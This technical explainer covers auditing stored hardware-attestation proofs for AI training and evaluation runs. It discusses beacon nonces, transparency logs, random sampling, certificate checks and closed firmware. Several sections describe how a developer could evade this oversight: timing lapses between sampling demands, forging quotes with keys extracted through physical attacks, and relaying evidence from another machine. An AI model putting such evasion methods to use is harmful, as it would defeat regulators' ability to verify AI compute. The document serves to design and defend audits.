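*ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for bank supervision, uses beacon values as nonces so that a corrupt examiner can't pick one that selects an easy sample of the bank's data. The examiner signs the value so that the bank knows the request is genuine. A stored proof should leave out this signature, because the developer would have to wait for the examiner, which would make the proof interactive.

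### The latest time

A beacon value does not limit how late a quote could have been made. In September, a developer can have its chips sign a value from the beacon's March archive. The proof therefore also needs evidence that the quote existed soon after v appeared.

One source of such evidence is a time-stamp authority. The developer sends it a hash of the quote, and the authority returns a signed token, usually in the format of RFC 3161, another IETF document. According to *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a token contains the hash, the time and a serial number, and can also include the accuracy of the clock. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* (Birkholz, Fossati and Riechert, 2026) defines a standard way to attach a token to a signed message. The authority sees only a hash, so it learns nothing about the server. But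 a dishonest authority could put a false date on a token, and nothing in the token would reveal it.

Backdating is harder in a transparency log, a public record to which the operator can only add. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the root, remains. At short intervals it signs the current root and the time. To show that a quote's hash is in the log, the developer needs one neighbouring hash from each level. For a log with 1,048,576 entries, that means 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

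Independent observers save the signed roots and check that each new one only adds entries to the previous one. If the operator inserted an entry in September and dated it March, the new root for March would differ from the one that observers had saved. If no independent observer saved a root in March, the log gives no more assurance than a time-stamp authority. The developer also has to keep the signed root and the neighbouring hashes.

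The log entry for the quote's hash also dates the GPU reports, because the quote covers them. The report data also needs to include a hash of the evaluation results, because a log entry that lists the quote and the results side by side shows that both existed when the entry was made, but not that this virtual machine produced the results.

### An example with a 40-second window

The following times are invented:

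| Time (UTC) | Event | What the auditor can see a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The beacon publishes v | The beacon's signed record |
| 14:00:03 | The virtual machine calculates n and sends it to the GPUs | Nothing |
| 14:00:09 | The last GPU signs its report | n in each report, but no time |
| 14:00:11 | The quoting enclave signs the quote | The hash of n and the reports, but no time |
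| 14:00:38 | The log's operator signs a root that covers the quote | The signed root and the path to it |

Suppose the clocks of the beacon and the log can each be wrong by up to one second. The beacon may have published v as early as 13:59:59, and the operator may have signed the root as late as 14:00:39. The auditor can conclude that all nine chips signed within those 40 seconds, but cannot determine the exact time of the quote, 14:00:11.

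Delays by the developer can only widen the window. If the developer had used the beacon value from 13:00, the window would be one hour and 40 seconds long, and the chips would still have signed within it. The auditor therefore doesn't need to trust the developer about time. The window can be wrong only if the beacon or the log fails. The chips may have signed before it began if v leaked early, or after it ended if somebody backdated the log.

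### How this compares with the methods in RFC 9334

Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to judge how recent a report is. In the third, a distributor regularly sends every participant a new epoch identifier, a value that marks the current period. Many machines can use the same identifier, and only the distributor needs a clock.

| | Timestamp | Nonce | Epoch identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose clock matters | The attester's | The verifier's | The distributor's |
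| What the verifier has to keep | Nothing for each report | Every nonce it sent and when | The last few identifiers |
| Main weakness | Many TEEs have no clock they can trust | It takes an extra exchange of messages | An attacker can delay identifiers |
| Use to an auditor a year later | Little, if the developer controls the clock | None, unless the auditor sent the nonce | Good, if nobody could predict the identifier and its date is on record |

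A beacon value is an epoch identifier that nobody can predict. RFC 9334 doesn't generally require epoch identifiers to be unpredictable, and mentions a signed counter as a possible identifier. A developer could include tomorrow's counter value in a report today. The *Epoch Markers* draft has a similar weakness, because it lets a report include either the complete signed marker or only the value inside, which can be a plain time. For a stored proof, the developer should use the complete marker, because it includes the distributor's signature, which the developer can't forge.

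Delays are a serious problem in a live system because a compromised router can hold back new identifiers and get a verifier to accept old evidence as current. Delays matter less for a stored proof, because the auditor looks up when the value was published, so a delay only lengthens the window.

The closest earlier design is *Time-Based Uni-Directional Attestation* (Fuchs, Birkholz and colleagues, 2022). An authority distributes signed timestamps, the machine includes them in its evidence, and the resulting log can show the machine's past states to someone who never sent a challenge. The design relies on a counter inside a TPM to measure the time since the last signed timestamp. A TDX quote has no such counter, so each quote needs its own beacon value. Fuchs and colleagues also wanted old records to stay believable if a key leaks later, provided the machine recorded them promptly. Their draft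 expired in January 2023.

### Dating the launch

Like an ordinary nonce, a beacon value dates the signatures but not the measurements, so the MRTD in the quote from 14:00:11 may be three weeks old. Under RFC 9334, a verifier that trusts the machine to give the measurement's age correctly adds that age to the report's age before comparing the total with the threshold, but a TDX quote doesn't include the measurement's age.

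Beacon values can partly fill this gap. At launch, the host can put the hash of a current beacon value into a field that nobody can change afterwards, such as HOST_DATA on AMD or MROWNERCONFIG on Intel. Every later report then shows that the virtual machine started after that value was published.

Software inside the virtual machine can do the same with a runtime register. If the launcher first adds the beacon value v and then the measurement m of the benchmark script, the register changes from R to

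H(H(R ‖ v) ‖ m)

The order of recording affects the result, so the launcher must have recorded the script after v became public. *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2026) allows a similar approach with an ordinary nonce, which a machine can receive before a reboot and include in the evidence it collects afterwards.

### From a moment to a period

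Suppose the regulator requires the server to stay in its approved state for a 30-day training run. If the only proofs are at the start and the end, the developer knows that nobody will ask for evidence in between. A proof every minute would close the gap, but the archive would then contain 43,200 proofs, each with nine reports.

Random sampling reduces the number of proofs needed. Every minute, anyone can calculate a hash from the new beacon value and the server's label. If the hash is divisible by 60, the developer has to produce a proof with that beacon value and log it before a deadline. This happens with probability 1/60 each minute, or 24 times a day on average, and nobody can predict when. A 30-day run produces about 720 proofs.

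Now suppose the server leaves the approved state for three hours. It escapes the demand in any one minute with probability 59/60. The minutes are independent, so the probability that it escapes all 180 is

(59/60)^180 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. Other lapses give these values:

| Length of the lapse | Probability of escaping every demand |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 85% |
| 1 hour | 36% |
| 3 hours | 5% |
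| 6 hours | 0.2% |

To find how many minutes it takes to bring the probability down to δ, with a demand probability of p per minute, the auditor can use

minutes = ln δ / ln(1 − p)

For δ = 1% and p = 1/60, the answer is 274 minutes, or a little over four and a half hours.

Requiring a proof at a fixed time every hour would take the same number of proofs and catch every lapse longer than an hour, but the developer could leave the approved state for most of every hour without being detected. Under random sampling, the chance of detection depends on the total lapsed time, so eighteen ten-minute lapses are as likely to be detected as one three-hour lapse. Lapses on different servers also add up if each server has its own label. Ten servers that lapse together for 18 minutes have a 5% chance of going undetected. An auditor concerned about both long and short lapses could require hourly proofs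 as well as random ones.

These figures treat every missing proof as a violation. Because networks sometimes fail, a regulator may want to excuse one missed demand per run. A three-hour lapse would then go unpunished if it contained no demands or only one. Such a lapse contains three demands on average, so the probability that it goes unpunished rises to about 20%.

### Deadlines and restoring the approved state

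The calculation assumes that a server outside the approved state can't return to it before the deadline. If the deadline is ten minutes and restarting the approved system takes five, the developer can wait for a demand, switch back and answer in time. The probability of escape is 100%, however often the demands come. With a deadline of 40 seconds, the same developer would answer too late.

The auditor therefore has to know how fast the developer could restore the approved state, which depends on what that state includes. If it includes only a confidential virtual machine, restoring it may take a second or two. The hypervisor can pause the virtual machine, use the processor for something else, and resume the virtual machine when a demand comes. The developer could even leave it running beside the undeclared work.

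The GPUs make it harder for the developer to return quickly to the approved virtual machine. If the developer takes the GPUs away from that machine, their encrypted sessions end. If the developer also turns off confidential mode, turning it back on requires a reset. The virtual machine then has to attest the GPUs again and reload the model's weights, which could take minutes for a large model. An auditor should time this on similar hardware before setting the deadline.

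Software can also stop the developer from hiding an interruption. If the measured program records every lost GPU session in a runtime register, the developer can get a clean register only by starting a new virtual machine. To expose such a restart, the program should create a key pair at startup, keep the private key in protected memory, and include a hash of the public key in every quote. A new virtual machine would have a different key pair. On AMD processors, REPORT_ID serves the same purpose.

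The developer also mustn't learn of the demands early. If someone at the beacon sends the developer the next hour's values, it can schedule its lapses between the demands and avoid detection every time. Hashing several beacons together reduces this risk, as it does for single proofs. The regulator should also publish the sampling rule and the server labels before the run starts. Without a fixed list of labels, a developer that missed a demand could claim that the server's label was different. In *ZK-SR117*, the supervisor similarly publishes examination times at the start of a period, such as a quarter, so that an examiner can't pick a convenient moment for a bank.

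## How an auditor checks a stored proof

The auditor can use the beacon value and the log entry to work out when the example server's chips signed the data, but must still decide whether the data support the developer's claim. They have the files the developer saved, their own copies of a few public keys, and anything the vendors have published since the run to check this with.

### What the stored package has to contain

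The package needs to include the chips' raw reports and their collateral, meaning the vendor-signed certificates, revocation lists and version-status lists that an auditor uses to judge a report.

| Item | What the auditor uses it for | Who could replace a lost copy |
|---|---|---|
| TDX quote | Reading the CPU's signed data | Nobody |
| Eight GPU reports with their certificates, and any NVSwitch reports | Reading the GPUs' signed data | Nobody |
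| Event log | Working out what the runtime registers cover | Nobody |
| Test results and any other files the report data covers | Recalculating the report data | Nobody |
| Revocation lists and answers from the day of the run | Checking that the vendor hadn't revoked a certificate | Possibly nobody |
| Version-status list from the day of the run | Checking that the firmware was current | Intel, if it keeps old editions |
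| Intel's certificates | Linking the quote to Intel's root key | Intel |
| NVIDIA's signed reference values and their certificates | Identifying the GPU firmware | NVIDIA, while it still publishes them |
| Virtual machine image and launch settings | Computing the expected measurements | Whoever built the image |
| Beacon record, signed log root and path | Dating the signatures | The beacon and the log, if they still run |

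One command saves most of the GPU evidence. According to NVIDIA's *Command Reference*, it writes a file with one entry per GPU, and each entry contains the architecture, nonce, raw report and certificates. It also works for NVSwitches.

Revocation data are easier to overlook, and the developer has to request and save them on the day of the run. NVIDIA's Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service returns a signed answer that a certificate is good, revoked or unknown. In the sample in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the service produced its answer on 11 September 2024, and the next update was due exactly 24 hours later. The service gives only a certificate's current status, so an auditor in 2027 can't use it to find out whether a certificate was good in March 2026.

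The developer should also put a hash of the collateral in the transparency log, because the dates in the vendors' files are only as reliable as the keys that signed them. For example, someone who stole the key that signs NVIDIA's revocation answers could sign a new answer with an old date.

### The checking procedure

The order of the steps matters little, except that the auditor should settle the policy first and the dates early.

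1. Write down the claim and the policy before opening the package. The policy sets the number of GPUs, the acceptable firmware and the longest acceptable time window.
2. Parse every file, using the edition of each format that applied at the time, and list what is missing.
3. Check the beacon's record and the log's signed root, and work out the window from a to b. Calculate the nonce n from the beacon value instead of copying it from the developer's files.
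4. Verify the CPU's certificates and signatures, from the auditor's own copy of Intel's root key down to the quote. Check that every certificate was valid during the window, and that the quoting enclave is one that Intel released.
5. Look up the processor's revocation status and firmware status in the lists that applied during the window.
6. Read the quote. Debugging must be off, and the measurements of the TDX module and the virtual machine's firmware must match reference values. Replay the event log and identify its entries.
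7. For each GPU report, verify the certificates, the revocation answers and the signature, and check that the report contains n.
8. Verify NVIDIA's signatures on the reference values for the driver and VBIOS versions in each report. Then compare the measurements.
9. Count the GPU reports, and check that every one comes from a different device.
10. Recalculate the hash over n and the GPU reports, and compare it with the quote's report data.
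11. Check that the software identified in step 6 would have stopped without these GPUs, and that the quote covers the results the developer submitted.
12. Repeat steps 5, 7 and 8 with the vendors' newest lists, and read the security advisories for any version whose status has changed.
13. Give a verdict of accept, reject or undetermined.

The auditor accepts a proof if every check succeeded and rejects it if a check failed, though a failure doesn't prove that the developer cheated. The result is undetermined if the auditor couldn't finish a check or can't use the files to rule out an innocent explanation for a failure. For example, a repaired H100 with an old driver can fail step 8. If the developer has a record of the repair, "undetermined" is a fairer result than "reject".

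If the policy is lenient about missing files, a developer could delete an event log that would expose an undeclared program, changing the verdict from "reject" to "undetermined". The policy should therefore count a missing item as a failed check when the developer was the only one who could have saved it.

### The example server, with three failures

Suppose the server ran its evaluation on 3 March 2026 and the auditor checks the package a year later. The version numbers and dates of flaws below are invented.

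For step 5, Intel publishes a signed list for each processor type. The list sets out combinations of security versions, from newest to oldest, and gives each one a status. The auditor goes down the list and stops at the first row whose minimum the server meets in every component. Real lists cover many components, but two are enough here:

| Minimum microcode | Minimum TDX module | Status in the list of March 2026 | Status in the list of March 2027 |
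|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | Not yet listed | Up to date |
| 8 | 5 | Up to date | Out of date |
| 6 | 4 | Out of date | Out of date |
| 3 | 2 | Revoked | Revoked |

The example server has microcode 8 and TDX module 5, so it was up to date on the day. The other checks in steps 1 to 11 also succeed. In step 12, the same versions are out of date, so the auditor reads the advisory to find out why. It describes a flaw that lets the host crash a confidential virtual machine. The host could already shut the machine down, so the flaw gave the developer no new way to change the result, and the auditor accepts the proof.

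Suppose instead that the TDX module was version 4. The microcode still meets the minimum in the second row, but the module doesn't, so the auditor moves down to the third row. This server was already out of date when it ran the evaluation. Intel had disclosed a flaw in module 4 the previous autumn, so the developer had time to install the fix and perhaps to learn how to exploit the flaw. The auditor rejects the proof, although every signature is valid.

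| Check | Complete package | Old TDX module | One GPU report missing | One GPU reported twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Time window | 40 seconds | 40 seconds | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |
| CPU firmware on the day | Up to date | Out of date | Up to date | Up to date |
| GPU reports | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Different GPUs | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Report data | Match | Match | Match | Match |
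| Verdict | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |

If the developer leaves out one GPU's report before making the quote, the report data still match because the developer calculated them from the other seven reports. The hash covers 32 + 7 × 48 = 368 bytes instead of 416, and only the count in step 9 reveals the problem. If the developer instead deletes a report after making the quote, it can supply that report's 48-byte hash. The report data then match, but the auditor has no signature or measurements for the eighth GPU.

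A GPU that appears twice has signed two reports with the same nonce. The two files can differ, so the auditor has to compare the device certificates, not just look for duplicate files.

### Certificates that have since expired

An expiry date limits when a key may sign but doesn't cancel the key's earlier signatures. The auditor should therefore compare the expiry date with the window from step 3, not with today's date.

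GPU collateral expires at very different times. In Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs' own certificates expire at the end of the year 9999, effectively never. The certificates behind the reference values expire in October 2027 for the VBIOS and December 2027 for the driver. The certificate behind NVIDIA's sample revocation answer expires on 31 October 2026. If the same certificate covered the answers the developer saved in March 2026, it would have expired four months before the auditor's check. The answers would still count, provided the log shows that they existed before the certificate expired.

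Without such a log entry, the auditor should treat an expired certificate as a weakness, because anyone who obtained the old key after the certificate expired could sign a backdated file. Today's revocation list might not show whether the certificate was revoked, since vendors may drop certificates from the list once they expire. The auditor would need the last list issued before the certificate expired.

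Software for live checks doesn't make this distinction. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to install a newer driver or VBIOS if the certificate for its manifest has expired, and to find a replacement if a device's certificate has expired. An operator can follow that advice, but an auditor can't change the driver used in a run that ended a year ago.

Revocation needs more judgement than expiry. A vendor may revoke a certificate because it has issued a replacement, or because somebody has stolen the key. NVIDIA's results have a field for the reason. A replacement doesn't affect old signatures, but a theft might, even if the vendor discovered it after the run, because the thief could already have had the key during the run.

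### Firmware flaws that come to light later

"Was this proof valid at the time?" and "Is it trustworthy given what is known now?" can have different answers. Let K_run be the collateral from the day of the run and K_now the vendors' newest collateral. With the earlier function, which checks that genuine chips in state e signed between a and b, the auditor makes two checks:

valid then = Verify(e, a, b, π, K_run)

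trustworthy now = Verify(e, a, b, π, K_now)

No package can contain K_now, because the developer sealed the package before that information was published. The auditor gets K_now from the vendors, so the check still requires no interaction with the prover.

A program can do most of the first check. The second needs a person to read the advisories, because the flaws behind an "out of date" result range from a harmless crash to a complete loss of isolation. If the flaw let the host write into the virtual machine's memory, the developer could have changed the model's answers, and the verdict should be undetermined. A flaw that only let the host read the memory can also matter, even though the developer already knows its own model, because the memory contains the keys for the encrypted GPU sessions. A host with those keys might have been able to alter the traffic, so the auditor can't dismiss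 such a flaw unless the advisory rules this out.

The log entry limits the damage from flaws that allow forgery. If an attacker first learned of a flaw in September, they couldn't have used it to forge a quote that was already in the log in March. The auditor therefore has to ask who could have known about the flaw by March. Chip makers often warn large cloud companies about a flaw months before publishing it, so a prover that is a large cloud company might have known.

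*Attestable Audit* proposes a design for certifying secret source code in which a certificate fails if the vendor revokes the firmware versions behind it. Someone then has to repeat the computation on a repaired machine. A developer that kept the model's weights could repeat a safety evaluation in the same way. Repeating a 30-day training run would usually cost too much, so the verdict on that run may have to remain undetermined.

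### Whether the check works offline

An auditor can check an archived TDX quote without a network connection, because Intel's open-source verification library takes the collateral and the date for expiry checks as inputs. To find out whether the quote was valid at the time of the run, the auditor supplies the collateral and date from then. Repeating the check with new collateral and today's date covers most of what the auditor needs to decide whether the quote is trustworthy now.

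NVIDIA's tools can do only part of this, and revocation is the main difficulty. The command-line tool can read a saved evidence file if the user supplies the original nonce, and NVIDIA's *RIM Store* describes a function for reading reference values from a local folder. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a check that runs on the user's own machine but still contacts NVIDIA's services for reference values and revocation answers. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes software that can cache a revocation answer, but only until the answer's next update is due, and the documentation lists no option for loading an older one.

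The auditor can skip the revocation check in NVIDIA's software and use general-purpose certificate tools to check the signature and dates on each saved answer. This takes some programming, but the files contain all the information needed. It is still simpler than pointing NVIDIA's software at the auditor's own server, which would return the saved answers. That approach may not work, because the software also checks that an answer contains the nonce from its latest request, and a saved answer can't contain it.

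NVIDIA also sells a local service for networks with no internet connection. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, the service stores copies of the reference values and revocation answers and requires an agreement with NVIDIA. The description doesn't mention past collateral, so an auditor can't assume the service can reconstruct the state of March 2026.

Checking offline also makes the auditor less dependent on the vendor. NVIDIA announced that all three of its attestation services would require an account key from 15 August 2025, so an auditor who checks online needs NVIDIA's permission. NVIDIA also collects users' IP addresses and the identities of the GPUs they check, and could therefore learn which developer's hardware an auditor was examining.

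### Raw evidence or a token from a verification service

A developer could save the auditor most of this work by following RFC 9334's passport model and storing a token, the signed result from a verification service. The auditor would then check one or two signatures and read a list of findings, such as "secure boot: true".

For a server like the example, Intel's service checks the TDX quote and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's service, which returns its own token. Intel's service then checks that token's certificate and copies NVIDIA's findings into the final token. An auditor who accepts the final token therefore relies on both services' checks and signing keys. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service issues no token.

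The token also leaves out information that the auditor might need later. In Intel's sample, the entry for each GPU shows that the measurements matched NVIDIA's reference values but doesn't include the measurements, so the auditor couldn't repeat the comparison if NVIDIA later corrected those values. The entry also gives the revocation status as "good" without the date of that status.

The auditor has to confirm that the signature on a token belongs to NVIDIA's online service. NVIDIA's command-line tool checks evidence on the user's own machine by default, and it signs those findings too. If the developer ran the check locally, the signed findings are no stronger evidence than the developer's own statement.

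A token from the day of the run is still useful as a supplement because it shows that a vendor's service, with its own connection to the revocation data, found the certificates good at the time. If the developer forgot to save the revocation answers, the token may be the best remaining evidence of what they were. If the auditor's own check of the raw reports gives a different result from the service's, one of them has made a mistake, which the auditor should find before giving a verdict.

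### Where reference values come from

The best reference values are those the auditor calculates, and an auditor can do this for more than the virtual machine's image. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports that Intel publishes the TDX module's source code with documentation and reproducible builds, so an auditor can also calculate the value to compare with MRSEAM.

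For GPU firmware, the auditor has to rely on NVIDIA for the expected measurements. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, the company generates a Reference Integrity Manifest, a signed file of these measurements, when it builds a driver or VBIOS. The measurements cover fixed hardware settings, the VBIOS, the hardware's state after start-up, some settings that change while the GPU runs, and the small programs that the driver loads onto the GPU.

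Anyone with an account key can download a manifest by name, such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 for one H100 driver. The download also includes the file's hash and the date of its last update. The date matters because a vendor can correct a manifest after release, so the developer should save the version from the day of the run.

IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* decodes the manifest for one of NVIDIA's network cards, which uses a newer format than the GPU files. The manifest contains five values: four 64-byte hashes and the number 1, whose meaning NVIDIA hadn't documented for that card. The file links to the certificate needed to check the signature but doesn't include it, so a developer who saved the manifest without also downloading the certificate would have an incomplete package.

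A match identifies the GPU's firmware but doesn't show that it is safe, as with a closed virtual machine image. NVIDIA calculates the expected values from the same build it releases, so the measurements would match even if that build contained a backdoor.

### What can be done about closed firmware

Reproducible builds are the most direct answer. If everyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, an auditor can read the code, build it and compare the hashes. But this requires the vendor to publish the code and someone competent to read it. According to *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework*, AMD had published the source of its SEV firmware without even basic documentation, which makes the code much harder to review.

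Attestable builds are for code that the owner wants to keep secret. As *Attestable Audit* describes the idea, which comes from Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), a TEE compiles the code and signs a statement that links the source to the finished program. The statement has three parts:

d_build = (h_S, h_C, m_B)

Here h_S is the hash of the source code, h_C is the hash of the build settings, and m_B is the measurement the finished program will have when it runs. The auditor learns that the program was built from that source, without seeing the program or the source. This isn't much use alone, because the auditor doesn't know what is in the source.

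*Attestable Audit*, which its author Takuma Imamura wrote for a workshop at the end of October 2026, adds a second TEE that inspects the same source code with automatic tools. These can include programs that search for known kinds of bug, programs that feed in random inputs to cause crashes, AI code reviewers and checkers of mathematical proofs. The second TEE signs

d_audit = (h_S, h_C, h_X, A, V)

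where h_X is the hash of any private extra material, such as a proof, A is the public configuration of the tools, and V is their findings. The auditor checks that h_S and h_C are the same in both statements and that m_B equals the measurement from the running machine. If so, the program on that machine came from source code for which these tools produced these findings.

This would help with step 11 if the example server's launcher were proprietary. The developer could have a proof checker confirm that the launcher always stops when a GPU isn't in confidential mode, without showing anyone the code. NVIDIA could in principle do the same for its VBIOS.

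The prototype implements only a small part of the design. It runs in an Intel SGX enclave on a Microsoft Azure server, where it checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. The enclave then produces a valid quote that covers the script's hash and the findings. Imamura tested only whether the prototype could produce these certificates. The prototype doesn't include an attestable build or the comparison with a running machine, and scanning a Python script is much simpler than analyzing GPU firmware.

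The design also has limits that a larger prototype wouldn't remove:

- The developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the regulator has to choose the tools and settings in advance.
- A clean result from random testing means only that no failure appeared during that test.
- The build and audit programs have to be open to inspection, or the auditor is simply trusting a different closed program.

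For archived runs, attestable builds should also be reproducible, even though the design doesn't require it. If the vendor revokes the firmware that the build TEE ran on, the owner has to build the program again. Unless the build is reproducible, the new copy will have a different measurement. A company can install the new copy in a live service but not in a finished run, so the old run's program would have no valid certificate.

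Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues argue in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* that reviewers often miss serious flaws for years, and that cloud services change too often for users to review each update first. They propose a public ledger in which software makers register a signed claim about every release before users trust it. The ledger returns a receipt that anyone can check locally. Because users' software would demand a receipt, a company couldn't secretly give one customer a special version, or later deny having shipped a backdoored one.

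A ledger receipt can show when a maker registered a release and whether it was still the newest on a given day, which would help an auditor establish which release was current in March 2026. The ledger's rules can also require software makers to deposit a copy of each program outside their own control. If suspicions arise years later, an investigator can then examine the program that ran, even if its maker has deleted it. For GPU firmware, this would require NVIDIA to take part.

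*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework* tries to make such measures comparable. It sorts reviewers into the maker's staff, outside experts with private access, and the general public, and has each reviewer sign a certificate for the component they examined. Its survey of more than 800 non-experts found that people were more comfortable sharing data with systems at the higher levels of transparency. This finding may persuade companies to publish more, but it isn't evidence that the reviewed systems are safer. The signed certificates are more useful to an auditor because they identify who is responsible if a review missed something.

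None of these methods covers the chip itself. Hardware has no scalable equivalent of a reproducible build, which would show that a chip matches a published design. Manufacturers can photograph hardware during production or take random samples apart. Apple photographs the hardware for its Private Cloud Compute servers during production, and has an outside party oversee hardware checks in its data centres.

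## When a valid signature does not mean a genuine environment

A false proof can pass every step of the auditor's check if the developer has extracted a signing key from a chip. Even if no key has been extracted, a genuine report may come from a different machine than the developer says.

### Keys taken from genuine chips

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on server processors, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. According to *Proof of Cloud*, these attacks extracted SGX attestation keys and also affect TDX, which is unsurprising because an SGX enclave signs every TDX quote. The paper puts the cost of Battering RAM and TEE.fail at under $1,000 each.

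Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the newest of the three attacks, lists the affected products. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on third-generation Xeon processors with the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail works on the fourth and fifth generations and on Xeon 6, which use DDR5. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail can also extract keys from AMD's SEV-SNP, and that an attacker can use stolen attestation keys to run AI work outside NVIDIA's GPU protections. The TEE.fail researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted keys from Intel machines with the status "up to date", so installing every security fix did not prevent the attack.

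Intel replied that the research doesn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD also declined to act on an attack that could break both the secrecy and the integrity of virtual machines, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. It did fix a flaw that might let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor, which signs reports. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* dates the first fixes to 2 December 2025, and a bit in the report's PLATFORM_INFO field shows whether a server has them. NVIDIA acknowledged TEE.fail and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

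### Why an AI audit is a hard case

The vendors' position makes sense for their usual customer, who rents a machine and worries about the host's software. *Mind the Gap* comes from Flashbots, the blockchain company where most of the people behind *Proof of Cloud* work. It distinguishes between the operator of the confidential virtual machine, the manager of the host's software, and the owner of the hardware. A company that rents from a large cloud provider is the operator, and it has a contract with the other two and can sue if something goes wrong.

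In an AI audit, the developer may have all three roles. It can then attack a processor in private for as long as it likes and replace any it breaks. If the auditor's policy accepts any genuine chip of the right type, the developer can use a key extracted from a second-hand server instead of attacking the server it declared. An auditor can make this harder by recording the identifiers of the declared chips before the run, but a developer that owns those chips can still attack them.

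On the example server, the developer would need only one stolen Intel key to forge a quote with the expected measurements and any report data it wanted, including a hash of false test results. The eight GPU reports could be genuine, since a GPU signs a report for anyone who requests one. Only the forged quote would link those reports to the results, by attesting to a program that never ran.

### Forged reports that look old

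Someone who steals a key in 2027 can also forge a report from 2026. The forger can take the beacon value for 3 March 2026 from the archive, fill in the firmware versions of that time and sign. Only the transparency log gets in the way. If b is the latest time at which the chips could have signed, according to the log, and L is the moment the key leaked, the proof keeps its value only if

b < L

How many proofs a leak affects depends on the key:

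| Key that leaks | What its holder can forge | Proofs that keep their value |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's signing key | Reports from that chip | Those from other chips, and those from this chip logged before the leak |
| A vendor's certificate-signing key | Reports from chips that don't exist | Those logged before the leak |
| The log operator's key | New signed roots with old dates | Those under a root that independent observers had already saved |

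An auditor will rarely know L. The TEE.fail researchers told Intel about their attack in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help, and the attack became public on 28 October. So at least one group could extract keys six months before most auditors had heard of the method, and others may have been able to do so earlier. A developer that extracts a key from its own server has no reason to tell anyone, so the vendor won't know to revoke it.

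Repeating the check with the vendor's newest lists may not help either. If the vendor considers the attack out of scope and issues no fix, it may still list the affected versions as current.

The example server signed its quote on 3 March 2026, four months after TEE.fail became public, so the log entry doesn't rule out a forgery that afternoon by a developer that already had a key. For any TDX proof made since October 2025, the auditor also has to ask who could have had physical access to the processor.

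The signature algorithms will also become less secure over time. Today's chips sign reports with elliptic-curve keys, and a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key, which every archived proof contains. No publicly known machine can do this yet. If one could, it would be like leaking every chip's key and every vendor's root key at once. Intel (2026) advertises "post-quantum ready" authentication for microcode updates, but this does not protect the signatures on stored quotes.

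Hash functions should withstand quantum computers much better than the signatures a log entry covers, so the entry can outlast them. The archive should hash the whole package again, including the old log evidence, and register the new hash under a newer signature algorithm. It should do this before the old algorithm becomes unsafe, because a renewal after L shows only that the package existed after L.

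### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

In a relay, one machine passes a request for evidence to another and presents the reply as its own, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key. If the measured software produced the test results and the quote covers them, the auditor is wrong only about where the machine is and who has physical access to it, as when the GPU is in a different building.

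The server's location used to seem like a minor detail, but a hobbyist can now afford to extract an attestation key. An auditor can therefore accept a quote only if the server was in a building where nobody would have tried to extract its key, and a standard quote can't show this.

Adding evidence from the data centre does not by itself solve this problem, because a developer can relay that evidence too. It could run the confidential virtual machine on a server in its own building, rent another server from a reputable cloud company, and take the data-centre evidence from the rented one. *Proof of Cloud* calls this a mix-and-match attack. As with the CPU and GPU reports, an auditor can detect it only if the two pieces of evidence are linked.

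### How Proof of Cloud links the quote to a data centre

The design, called Data Center Execution Assurance, takes its second piece of evidence from the TPM, a security chip on the server's board. The design requires the data-centre operator to issue the certificate for the TPM's identity key.

For a server that the customer rents whole ("bare metal"), where nobody trusts the host's software, the process has five steps:

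1. At startup, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology has the machine measure its firmware, its hypervisor and the program that provides a virtual TPM. The results go into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those two registers have approved values. If someone starts the server with a modified hypervisor, the key is unusable.
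3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key. This connects the virtual TPM to the operator's certificate.
4. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX quote.
5. The verifier checks both chains of certificates, the nonces and the hash. It also checks that the virtual TPM's registers agree with the runtime registers in the quote.

In the mix-and-match attack, the quote from the developer's own building would contain the hash of the wrong TPM key. Comparing registers isn't enough to catch the attack, because two servers running the same software have the same register values.

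On bare metal, TPM registers 17 and 18 also cover the hypervisor, which the TDX quote leaves out. When the cloud company manages the host, the customer can't inspect the hypervisor, and the company controls both the virtual TPM and its certificate. The link then depends on the company's honesty.

For a stored proof, the virtual machine could add the TPM key to the list it already hashes for the GPUs:

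report data = H(n, H(TPM key), H(G1), …, H(G8))

The TPM should sign the same n, and the developer would have to save the TPM's signed statements and certificates. This extends the published design, which uses live challenges and doesn't cover GPUs.

### Whom the auditor newly trusts

The auditor now also depends on the data-centre operator to keep intruders away from the hardware and to certify only TPMs in its own buildings. *Proof of Cloud* argues that an operator would lose more in reputation and revenue by attacking a customer's server than it could gain. Flashbots adds that cloud customers already trust the operator in this way, and that the design only makes this trust explicit and the operator identifiable.

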